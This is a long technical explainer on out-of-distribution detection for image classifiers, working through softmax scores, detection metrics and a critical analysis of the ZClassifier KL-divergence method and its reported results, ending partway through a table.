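# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by KL divergence from a class prototype, and how such scores fail on noise images

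## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it judged?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its builders usually assume that later pictures will belong to those same classes. The RBC Borealis tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* calls this the closed-world assumption and describes it as unrealistic outside the laboratory. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog".

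An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to flag images that come from a different source than the classifier's training data. These images usually belong to none of the classifier's classes. The detector should accept in-distribution (ID) images, which come from the same source as the training data. What happens after an image is flagged depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling for human help, moving to a safe state, or making no prediction.

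One kind of detector has the network output a probability distribution for each image, then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far that distribution is from the class's prototype, a reference distribution. *ZClassifier* (Shim, 2025) reported nearly perfect detection of house numbers and random noise with a classifier of this kind. Judging such a result requires knowing what an ordinary classifier computes and what the usual detection statistics measure.

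### From pixels to a predicted class

Take a photograph of a cat and a network with two classes. The early layers turn the pixel values into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logit. Suppose the logits come out as 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

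cat: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95

dog: e¹ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.05

The network predicts "cat", the class with the larger value.

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane must still divide all the probability between cat and dog. The winning class gets the least probability when the split is even, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. It can also get much more. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane that has the features that separate cats from dogs. Training gave the network no reason to learn how airplanes differ from both.

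Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Logits of 1 and −2 for "cat" and "dog" give "cat" the same probability, 0.95, as logits of 4 and 1. A high probability for "cat" therefore means that its logit is much higher than the one for "dog", but both logits may still be unusually low.

Adding a class for "none of these" is unreliable because "everything else" has no common appearance for a network to learn. Li and colleagues tried it with a network that learned keyboards and porcupines as its two known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another option, which RBC Borealis describes, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output (a sigmoid) for each class, so the outputs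 no longer compete and can all be low at once. Most published detection methods, however, keep the softmax classifier and add a check on top of it.

### A score and a threshold

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, describes an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as a scoring function and a threshold. The scoring function gives each image one number for how unfamiliar it looks, and the detector declares the image OOD if that number is above the threshold. Designing the score is the scientific problem, while the threshold is a practical choice about how many false alarms to tolerate. The user can set the threshold from in-distribution (ID) images alone, commonly so that 95% of them pass.

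The standard baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class (0.95 for the cat above). It comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They found that the softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own, since networks give high values even to pure noise. But OOD images tended to get lower values than ID images, and a detector needs only that difference.

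Bitterwolf and colleagues report the MSP threshold for two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accepting 95% of ID images required a threshold of 38%. An image could therefore be accepted as ID even when the network assigned more than half of the probability to classes other than the predicted one.

MSP is high for familiar images, so its sign must be reversed to score unfamiliarity. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines an energy score as minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator and treats high values as OOD. This score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy is −4.05 for logits of 4 and 1 and −1.05 for logits of 1 and −2, although both pairs have the same softmax probabilities.

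### Ten images and three statistics

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID images and five OOD images, with a high score meaning "unfamiliar":

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| OOD | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. The five OOD and five ID images form 25 pairs. The OOD images with scores 8, 9 and 10 score higher than all five ID images, and those with scores 5 and 6 score higher than all but the ID image at 7. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores but less informative about how a detector performs at a particular threshold.

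**FPR@95** (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) does fix a threshold, set so that 95% of ID images pass. It is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. With only five ID images, all five have to pass, so the threshold must lie just above 7. The OOD images at 5 and 6 also pass, which makes FPR@95 0.40.

Liu and colleagues use this definition, which treats ID images as the "positive" class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. On the ten scores above, that is one ID image in five, or 0.20 instead of 0.40. Because identical scores can give different FPR@95 values, a reader has to check which convention each paper uses before comparing them.

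AUROC and FPR@95 can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The energy score did better than MSP on FPR@95 (36% versus 48%) but worse on AUROC (0.910 versus 0.919). In tests on CIFAR-10 by Zhang and colleagues, the two scores had similar AUROCs. On near-OOD images, meaning photographs of other objects that resemble the training data in content and style, MSP reached 0.880 and energy 0.876. On far-OOD images (digits, textures, scenery), MSP reached 0.907 and energy 0.912. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that many newer methods did not consistently beat MSP.

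**AUPR** (the area under the precision-recall curve) is computed from a ranking of all the images from highest score to lowest, with OOD as the positive class. The precision at each OOD image is the fraction of images up to and including that one that are OOD, and AUPR is the average of these precisions. In the example they are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/6, which average to 0.93.

If each ID score is repeated ten times, there are 50 ID images and still five OOD images. The detector stays the same, and so does the chance that an OOD image outscores an ID one. But ten ID images now score 7, above the two lowest-scoring OOD images, so the precisions at those two images drop to 4/14 and 5/15, and AUPR falls to 0.72.

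| Case | AUROC | FPR@95 | AUPR (OOD positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ID, five OOD | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Each ID score repeated ten times | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Five and five, every OOD score below every ID score | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The choice of positive class also matters for AUPR, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it both ways. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, the same MSP scores gave an AUPR of 0.89 with ID as positive and 0.97 with OOD as positive. Guessing would have given 0.33 and 0.67, the shares of ID and OOD images in the test.

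Hendrycks and Gimpel included AUPR because they thought AUROC less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this widespread view is mistaken. They write both statistics as one minus an average false positive rate. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPR gives more weight to those with high scores and also includes the share of negatives in the test set as a factor. Which weighting is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, not on imbalance alone. In OOD detection, the group sizes are an arbitrary result of which datasets the experimenter used, so an AUPR reported without them is hard to interpret.

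### An AUROC near zero

The AUROC of 0 in the last row of the table means that the score separates the two groups perfectly but ranks every OOD image below every in-distribution image. Multiplying every score by −1 would change the AUROC to 1. A score with no information about the two groups would rank the OOD image higher in about half of the comparisons, for an AUROC near 0.5.

A version of ZClassifier trained without its KL term had an AUROC of 0.0122 on SVHN, which Shim describes as failing to detect OOD inputs entirely. That is a fair description of a detector that flags high scores, since it would have let the SVHN house numbers through. The score still held signal, because in nearly 99% of pairs of one in-distribution image and one SVHN image, the SVHN image got the lower score. Flipping the sign afterward would not make the detector a success, because the person deploying it has to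 choose the direction before seeing the OOD images, and another kind of OOD image might fall on the opposite side.

A reversed ranking is harder to spot from AUPR than from AUROC, because AUPR's minimum is not zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that even the worst possible ranking has a nonzero area, which depends only on the proportion of positives. For two large groups of equal size, this minimum is about 0.31. For five against five, their small-sample formula gives the 0.35 in the table. A reader could therefore mistake an AUPR of 0.31 for the score of a weak detector when the ranking is completely reversed.

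### KL divergence

MSP and energy each reduce the logits to a single number. Shim's score instead compares two probability distributions using KL divergence, which measures how poorly a distribution *q* approximates another distribution *p*. KL divergence is the average, over values drawn from *p*, of the logarithm of the ratio of *p*'s density to *q*'s density. If the distributions are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Otherwise it is positive, and it has no upper limit.

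For two one-dimensional Gaussians (bell curves) the average has a closed form. Let *p* have mean μ and variance σ², and let the reference *q* have mean *m* and variance 1. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = ½ [ (μ − m)² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ]

If μ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and *m* = 0, the squared distance between the means is 1, σ² − 1 is −0.75, and −ln 0.25 is 1.386. These add up to 1.636, and the divergence is half of that, about 0.82. The difference in means contributes 0.50, and *p* being too narrow contributes 0.32. A *p* that is too wide also raises the divergence, which is 0.81 when the means are equal and the variance is 4. A high value alone therefore does not show whether the distribution is in the wrong place or has the wrong width.

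KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. For the same pair of Gaussians, it is 0.82 from *p* to *q* but 2.81 from *q* to *p*, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes the divergence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 as a score for OOD images. Shim sums one term of the above form per class, with the prototype as the reference. Both scores need a threshold, since whether 0.82 is suspicious depends on the scores ID images usually get.

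### Noise images, noisy photographs and noisy logits

"Noise" has three meanings in this literature, and two of them occur in Shim's paper alone.

In a noise image, every pixel is drawn at random from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. The image contains no object, so a detector ought to flag it. Hendrycks and Gimpel used both kinds of noise as OOD test sets, and Shim does the same.

Adding noise to a photograph is different, because a grainy picture of a dog still shows a dog. Researchers call this a covariate shift, meaning that the appearance changes but the correct label does not. They have disagreed about how a detector should respond. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that the first such tests counted all these images as OOD, while later work counted them as ID on the grounds that a good classifier should handle them. Zhang and colleagues take the later view in their "full-spectrum" tests,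 which add photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ID group. A detector that flags grainy photographs would score well under the first rule and badly under the second. Neither result would carry over to images of pure noise.

In another test, the experimenter runs ordinary test photographs through the network, adds noise to the resulting logits, and counts how often the predicted class is still correct. Shim reports this under the heading of calibration robustness. The test measures the margin between the predicted class and the others. It uses no OOD images, so a good result is not evidence that the classifier can recognise them.

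## How does divergence from a class prototype become an alarm?

ZClassifier replaces the single logit for each class with a Gaussian, which has a mean that serves as the logit and a variance around it. Shim's score measures how far these Gaussians are from the ones that training sets as targets for a class. Working through the arithmetic by hand shows which unfamiliar images the score could flag and which it would miss. The worked values and derivations below follow from Shim's equations, but Shim does not report them.

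### From an image to a score

When a network classifies a photograph of a truck into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its last layer outputs 20 numbers, a mean and a log-variance for each class. The variance is *e* raised to the power of the log-variance, so it is always positive. The network predicts the class with the largest mean.

Each class also has a prototype that stays fixed during training. The prototype for class *k* is N(e_k, I), where e_k is a one-hot vector, with 1 in position *k* and 0 everywhere else, and I means that every variance is 1. For example, the truck prototype has a mean of 1 for "truck", a mean of 0 for the nine other classes, and ten variances of 1.

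The model treats the ten curves as independent, so the divergence from a prototype is the sum of ten one-dimensional divergences. Write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of a class, and *t* for its target mean (1 for the prototype's own class, 0 for the rest):

score = ½ × sum over the ten classes of [ (μ − t)² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ]

The first term is the mean part and depends on the prototype. The other terms make up the variance part, which is the same for all ten prototypes.

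If every variance equals 1, the variance part vanishes and the score is half the squared distance between the ten means and the one-hot vector. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) used this simpler geometry before ZClassifier. It trained ordinary logits to cluster around fixed one-hot "anchors" and rejected images that fell far from all of them. Its anchors had a 10 where ZClassifier has a 1, which affects confidence.

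Here is the score for several possible outputs, all measured against the truck prototype:

| Output | Mean part | Variance part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the prototype | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means of 0.5 for truck and automobile, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All means 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All means 0, all variances 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.18 | 3.68 |
| Mean of 5 for truck, 0 for the rest | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
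| All means 0, all variances 4 | 0.50 | 8.07 | 8.57 |

An output with no evidence for any class scores only 0.50. Fairly small changes in variance can add about as much because there are ten variances. If each rises to 1.5, together they add 0.47. The score also penalises overshooting. A mean of 5 for "truck" would be a normal, confident logit in an ordinary classifier, but here it scores 16 times as high as an output with no evidence.

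That penalty may explain why the ranking reversed when Shim removed the KL term. Cross-entropy alone rewards large logits and doesn't keep them near 1. Familiar images could then score 8 or more, while unfamiliar images with weak logits scored about 0.5.

### What the training loss does to the means

During training the label is known, so the loss can use the correct prototype:

loss = cross-entropy + 10 × score against the correct class's prototype

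The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, which is computed from the means. Shim chose the factor of 10 by trial.

Cross-entropy always falls as the mean for the correct class rises, while the KL term is lowest when that mean is 1. If the network can fit a training image perfectly, their combined loss is lowest when the correct mean is about 1.075 and the others are about −0.008. That output has a score of 0.003, so the optimum is practically the same as the prototype.

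The means come to approximate class probabilities because the network cannot fit every image perfectly. Suppose a group of training images has nearly the same features, but 70% are trucks and 30% are automobiles. The network has to give them all roughly the same output, and the output with the smallest average squared distance to their prototypes is the average of those prototypes. The best means are therefore close to 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "automobile", with cross-entropy shifting them only slightly.

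For a mixture of prototypes, the score measures ambiguity among the known classes, much as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. With all variances at 1, an image split between two classes scores the square of the smaller share, so the 70/30 image scores 0.09 against the truck prototype. An even split over all ten classes scores 0.45, the highest score any mixture of prototypes can have against its nearest prototype. An ambiguous photograph of a truck can therefore have the same score as an unfamiliar object that looks half like a truck and half like an automobile.

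An out-of-distribution (OOD) image that lands exactly on a prototype scores 0, and no threshold can catch it without also rejecting in-distribution (ID) images that score 0. The loss doesn't prevent this. It pulls training images towards the prototypes but doesn't push other images away, because training never includes any. An airplane that an ordinary cat-dog classifier confidently labels "cat" could land on the cat prototype for the same reason.

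Results from one-hot anchors suggest that inputs from unknown classes often land near a known class's centre when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Miller and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, used the other four as unknowns, and compared the two groups' distances to the nearest class centre. The overlap between the two distributions, measured by the Bhattacharyya coefficient (1 for identical distributions, 0 for no overlap), was 0.946 after ordinary cross-entropy training and 0.868 after anchor training, so the anchors left most of it in place.

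### Can the variances flag what the means miss?

An OOD image whose mean matches a prototype's would still get a high score if its variances were unusual. Shim expects such variances, writing that OOD samples get high scores from "misaligned means and inflated variances". The printed loss supports this expectation less than it might seem to.

The cross-entropy term uses only the means, so the variances affect the loss only through the KL term. For each class, that part of the loss is 5 × (σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is smallest at σ² = 1. This expression doesn't depend on the image or its label, so the best variance is exactly 1 for every class and every training image, clear or blurred.

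So the network is learning to output constant variances rather than to estimate uncertainty with them. It can output the same variances for every image by setting the weights behind the log-variances to zero. The variance part would then be 0 for all images, including OOD ones. The variance part can flag an OOD image only if the network fails to reproduce the constant away from the training data.

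Such a failure is quite possible, because training has to cancel the log-variances only for the features that training images produce. If an OOD image activates some other combination of features, leftover weights could move its log-variances away from 0, and the exponential magnifies any upward movement. A log-variance of 3 adds 8.0 to the score for that class, while a log-variance of −3 adds 1.0. But detection would then depend on accidents of initialisation and optimisation. A longer training run or stronger weight decay, which shrinks unused weights, could weaken the detector without changing its classification accuracy.

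Research on how networks extrapolate gives some reason to expect the constant to hold. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the best constant prediction, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. The trend appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on the bias terms, which roughly encoded the best constant.

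For ZClassifier with ten equally common classes, the best constant output has every mean at 0.1 and every variance at 1. An image that produced this output would score 0.45 against its nearest prototype, all of it from the means.

A more informative variance would require a loss that ties it to prediction error, like one that Kang and colleagues tested. Their regression networks also output a mean and a variance, but the loss divided the squared prediction error by the variance. A network forced to ignore its input makes large errors, so its best constant output has a large variance. The predicted variance did rise as images became less familiar. In ZClassifier's loss, the variance doesn't divide the error, and the best constant variance is 1, the same as for every training image.

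Kang and colleagues mostly tested familiar classes in altered form, such as blurred photographs or sketches, so applying their finding to house numbers or noise images is an extrapolation. They also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause mistakes, produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images, and the network's outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when a network trained to predict age was given photographs of faces with impulse noise (isolated corrupted pixels).

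*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats outputs drifting to a constant and outputs growing to extreme values as two versions of the same failure, with the architecture determining which occurs. Softmax outputs cannot grow to extreme values because they must sum to 1, and normalisation layers also limit signals. An unnormalised output on a low-dimensional input has neither limit and grows to extreme values. ZClassifier falls between these cases because its inputs are high-dimensional images, but its score uses raw means and log-variances that never pass through a softmax. If those outputs become extreme, the score will be large and the alarm will work.

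### Sampled logits

Shim also describes sampling logits during training by adding noise with the predicted variance to each mean. The cross-entropy as printed doesn't include these samples, but an implementation might have used them. *Variational Classification*, a related method, does treat the softmax inputs as samples of a latent variable.

If the cross-entropy used the samples, the variances would matter to it. Noise in the logits sometimes lowers the cross-entropy and sometimes raises it, but because the function is convex it raises it on average. The cross-entropy would therefore favour smaller variances, while the KL term pulled them towards 1. The best variance for a class would be

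σ² = 1 / (1 + a/10)

where *a* is the average of p(1 − p) over the samples and *p* is the softmax probability of that class.

The variance would now depend only slightly on the image. Because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, the best variance always lies between 0.976 and 1, and the variance part of the score on a training image would stay below 0.002. The more doubtful classes would, perhaps surprisingly, get slightly smaller variances, because the average *a* is largest when the probability is near 0.5.

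If the weight on the KL term were lowered from 10 to 0.1, the best variance could fall to 0.29. Shim also describes giving each class several latent dimensions and averaging over them. This reduces the effect of the noise on the final logit, which brings the best variances even closer to 1. With the stated weight of 10, sampling therefore does not make the variances useful estimates of uncertainty.

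### Which prototype, when nobody knows the class?

The training formula needs the correct label to choose a prototype. At test time there is no label, and an OOD image may not have a correct class. The obvious choices are the prototype of the predicted class or the closest prototype.

For ZClassifier these are the same choice. Expanding the square in the formula gives

score against class k = variance part + ½ × (sum of the squared means) + ½ − (mean of class k)

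Only the last term depends on the class, so the predicted class, which has the largest mean, also has the smallest divergence. The class with the smallest divergence could differ from the predicted class if the prototypes had unequal lengths or variances.

Another option is to drop the prototypes and compare every image with a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), in which all means are 0 and all variances are 1. The score is then the variance part plus half the sum of the squared means. A third is to average the divergences from all ten prototypes. These alternatives order the same outputs very differently:

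| Output, with all variances 1 | Nearest prototype | N(0, I) | Average of ten prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a prototype | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Halfway between two prototypes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| All means 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All means 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One mean of 5, the rest 0 | 8.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

Measured against the nearest prototype, a perfect ID image, such as a truck, scores 0 and an image with no evidence for any class scores 0.50, which is the order a detector needs. Against N(0, I), the two scores swap, so the detector would rank the perfect truck as more suspicious than the image with no evidence. Averaging over the prototypes also reverses the order, because a perfect truck is far from the nine other prototypes. All three versions would still flag an overshooting output, such as the one in the last row.

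If the network's outputs for unfamiliar images drift towards the best constant, as the results of Kang and colleagues suggest, the choice of target decides whether the detector works. Such images would score 0.45 against the nearest prototype, compared with 0.003 for a well-fitted training image. Against N(0, I), they would score 0.05 and the training image 0.58. Dinari and Freifeld address a similar concern in *Variational- and Metric-Based Deep Latent Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where training deliberately leaves the area around the origin free for OOD data. A score against N(0, I) instead treats the origin as the most familiar location.

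The ZClassifier paper is inconsistent about which target it used. The first version refers to "learned class-wise distributions", although its prototypes are fixed. The second describes a comparison of each output with "a uniform target distribution", then concludes that divergence "from class prototypes" is a good signal. Shim's latest version gives the standard normal as the target.

Shim cannot have meant the uniform target literally, because the divergence from a Gaussian to a uniform distribution over any finite range is infinite. The Gaussian always puts some probability outside the range. Shim might have meant the divergence of the softmax probabilities from an even split over the classes. That divergence would be 0.073 for a perfect ID image and 0 for an image with all means at 0, so it would also put them in the wrong order.

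If the experiments used the standard normal, the nearly perfect detection that Shim reports could not have come from images whose outputs faded towards zero. The OOD images would have needed longer mean vectors than the ID images, or abnormal variances. The variances would not have to be far from 1. With all means at 0, variances of 1.6 give a score of 0.65, already above the 0.58 of a well-fitted training image. Plotting the mean and variance parts of the score separately would show which produced the result.

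Matching the training loss to this target would not fix the ordering. If training also pulled every image towards N(0, I), as the abstract of the second version suggests, the best mean for the correct class would be only about 0.09. A well-fitted image would then score 0.004, and an output with all means at 0 would still score lower, at 0.

Using labels at test time can make the detector appear to catch images that it would miss in practice. SVHN has ten classes of its own, the digits 0 to 9, so a program could feed its labels into the training formula without raising an error. An SVHN image that landed exactly on a prototype that didn't match its label would then score 1 instead of 0.

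### How confident can a classifier be at its prototype?

The prototypes also restrict the softmax probabilities. At a prototype the correct class has a logit of 1 and the others have logits of 0, so with ten classes the correct class gets

e¹ / (e¹ + 9) ≈ 0.23

At the optimum of the full loss, where cross-entropy has slightly raised the correct class's mean, this probability is about 0.25. With 100 classes, it is 0.027 at the prototype and 0.029 at the optimum. A classifier that met its training target exactly would always pick the right class but give it a probability of only about 25%, or 3% with 100 classes.

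Rearranging the means would not raise the confidence. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) proves a formula for the largest softmax probability for logits that average zero and have limited length. Subtracting 0.1 from every mean of a ten-class prototype makes them average zero without changing the softmax, and the formula then gives the same 0.23. More confidence requires a longer vector, which the KL term penalises.

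The score penalizes high confidence heavily. An output that gives the predicted class a probability of 50% scores at least 0.64 against the nearest prototype, which is already higher than the score of an output with no evidence for any class. At 95%, the score is at least 7.7. The detector therefore treats ordinary levels of confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This could help detect OOD images to which a normal classifier would wrongly assign high confidence, but it also means that a well-trained ZClassifier cannot be highly confident about any input.

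Other methods that restrict the logits avoid this low limit on the softmax probability by using a larger scale. Miller and colleagues gave their anchors a length of 10, which would allow a probability of 0.9996 with ten classes, and their results changed little for lengths between 5 and 20. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) rescales every logit vector to length 1/τ, for an adjustable temperature τ, and proves that this limits the softmax probability. At τ = 0.1, the vector has length 10 and the limit for ten classes is again above 0.999. ZClassifier's limit is low because it sets the length to 1, not because it uses prototypes.

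Shim claims that ZClassifier improves calibration without any temperature adjustment after training. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The ResNet version of ZClassifier had an accuracy of 84% on CIFAR-10. If its test outputs were near the optimum of the printed loss, its confidence would be about 25%, which is 59 percentage points too low. Correcting this would require dividing the means by about 0.28, the kind of adjustment that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The means, which approximate class probabilities, would be a better measure of confidence than the softmax computed from them.

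The variances cannot act as the built-in temperature Shim proposes, because the best variance is 1 for every training image and the softmax formula, as printed, uses only the means.

Shim's evidence for calibration is the logit-noise test, which is weak evidence that confidence matches accuracy. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* shows that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability. Multiplying them by ten would make any classifier much more resistant to noise of a given size without improving its accuracy. An overconfident classifier would do better on the test while becoming more overconfident.

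The noise results, however, can be used to check the derivation above. At the optimum of the printed loss, the correct class's mean exceeds the others by only 1.08. With noise of standard deviation 1.11 on each of ten such logits, the correct class would have the highest logit only about a third of the time. Shim reports 75% accuracy at that noise level, which would require a gap of roughly 3 between the means.

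So the trained network probably was not at the optimum of the printed loss, or the test differed from its description. The KL term may have had less weight than the stated factor of 10, for example because the code averaged it over classes instead of summing it. Or the code may have added the noise before averaging over several latent dimensions, which would have weakened the noise. With a gap of 3, the softmax probability would be about 0.69, much closer to the accuracy of 84%. The ceiling of 25% therefore applies to the method as printed, but not necessarily to the network that Shim trained. Comparing that network's confidence with its accuracy would show whether it applies there too, but Shim's calibration tables contain only accuracy under noise.

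## What did the ZClassifier experiments find, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Shim, the sole author, posted two versions of the ZClassifier paper in July 2025 and a third in August. The July experiments use CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data and compare ResNet-18 with VGG-11. Only ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Shim also trained a network without the KL term, and ordinary softmax classifiers with both architectures. The August version adds CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, as a second ID dataset.

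ZClassifier's main appeal is that it needs only one pass per image, no second model, and no out-of-distribution (OOD) images during training. Some other ways of estimating uncertainty need several networks, or several runs of one network with parts of it randomly switched off. ZClassifier's extra outputs don't seem to hurt classification. Shim reports 84% accuracy for the ResNet version and 81% for the VGG version, compared with 81% for a softmax classifier and 83% for the network without the KL term.

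The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score also need only one pass and no OOD images, so the method has to detect OOD images better than they do. These are the July results with CIFAR-10 as ID:

| Statistic | OOD images | ResNet | VGG | No KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | SVHN | 0.9994 | 0.8333 | 0.0122 |
| AUROC | Gaussian noise | 0.9997 | 0.9528 | 0.0208 |
| AUROC | Uniform noise | 0.9992 | 0.9298 | 0.0184 |
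| AUPR | SVHN | 0.9994 | 0.5573 | 0.1540 |
| AUPR | Gaussian noise | 0.9998 | 0.9511 | 0.3076 |
| AUPR | Uniform noise | 0.9996 | 0.9455 | 0.3093 |
| FPR@95 | SVHN | 0.0000 | 0.4114 | 1.0000 |
| FPR@95 | Gaussian noise | 0.0000 | 0.2152 | 1.0000 |
| FPR@95 | Uniform noise | 0.0000 | 0.4424 | 1.0000 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the ResNet version rejects practically every SVHN house number and every noise image at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The VGG version is much weaker and would accept 41% of the house numbers. Its AUROC is better on uniform noise than on SVHN, but its FPR@95 is slightly worse, so the two metrics can rank the same test sets differently.

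### The network without the KL term

Shim describes the result without the KL term as a collapse in which the logits stop carrying information, the ID and OOD scores overlap, and detection falls to "essentially chance level".

An AUROC of 0.0122 means that the two groups' scores barely overlap but are ranked in reverse. Flipping the sign of the score would give AUROCs of 0.988 on SVHN, 0.979 on Gaussian noise and 0.982 on uniform noise, all higher than those of the VGG version trained with the KL term.

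Flipping the sign would also reduce FPR@95 on SVHN to at most about 24%. An AUROC of 0.9878 means that, on average, 1.22% of OOD images are ranked on the wrong side of a given ID image. Even if all of these errors involved the worst-ranked 5% of ID images, FPR@95 would be at most 0.0122/0.05, or about 24%.

The chance-level accuracy can be explained by a detector that accepts 95% of ID images and every OOD image. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, it would classify 47.5% of them correctly. With SVHN as the OOD set, it would get only about 26% right, because SVHN has more images than the CIFAR-10 test set. Shim reports accuracies "near or below 50%" for this network.

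The network separated in-distribution from OOD images even without the KL term, though this doesn't make it a usable detector. The KL term's main effect may therefore have been to give OOD images the higher scores, rather than to create the separation.

### Recovering the group sizes from AUPR

The AUPR values support this reading and also fill in some details that Shim left out. When a ranking is completely reversed, all the negatives come before the first positive. Let *r* be the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. By the time a fraction *t* of the positives has appeared, the precision is

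rt / (1 + rt)

Averaging this over *t* from 0 to 1 gives

minimum AUPR = 1 − ln(1 + r) / r

Boyd and colleagues proved this formula, using the share of positives instead of the ratio *r*. With equal groups, the minimum is 0.307. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so if ID is the positive class, *r* is 0.384 and the minimum is 0.154.

| | AUROC | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, noise | FPR@95 |
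|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.95 |
| Complete reversal | 0 | 0.154 | 0.307 | 1.00 |
| Reported without the KL term | 0.012 to 0.021 | 0.154 | 0.308 and 0.309 | 1.00 |

The match suggests that Shim treated ID images as positive and used as many noise images as CIFAR-10 test images. If OOD images were the positive class, the lowest possible AUPR on the full SVHN test set would be 0.508, far above the reported value.

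A separate result is consistent with group sizes of 10,000 ID images and 26,032 SVHN images. Shim reports that the ResNet version, with a fixed threshold, accepted 95% of ID images, rejected 100% of SVHN images (rounded), and was right on 98.6% of all images. Those rates give an overall accuracy of 98.6% for these group sizes, but 97.5% for equal groups.

VGG's AUPR of 0.56 on SVHN isn't directly comparable with its 0.95 on noise, because random guessing would score 0.28 on SVHN and 0.50 on noise.

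### Why might the ranking have reversed?

The published results don't settle this, so the explanations here are conjecture. The explanation may start with familiar images producing stronger signals. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that cross-entropy keeps rewarding probabilities closer to 1, which forces the features and class weights to grow. *T2FNorm* (2023) notes that ID images generally have larger feature vectors than OOD images. Similarly, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that ID images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes.

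The size of an image's feature vector can distort a score that measures distance from a fixed point. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. In one of their networks, images with larger feature vectors scored as less familiar, whether they were ID or OOD. Shrinking the features of OOD images made them harder to detect. But Müller and Hein found that OOD images don't always have smaller features, so another architecture could produce a different ranking.

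In ZClassifier, strong signals could raise the score through the means or through the variances. Shim's logit-noise test gives a clue about the means. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Standard deviation of noise | ResNet | VGG | Softmax | No KL term |
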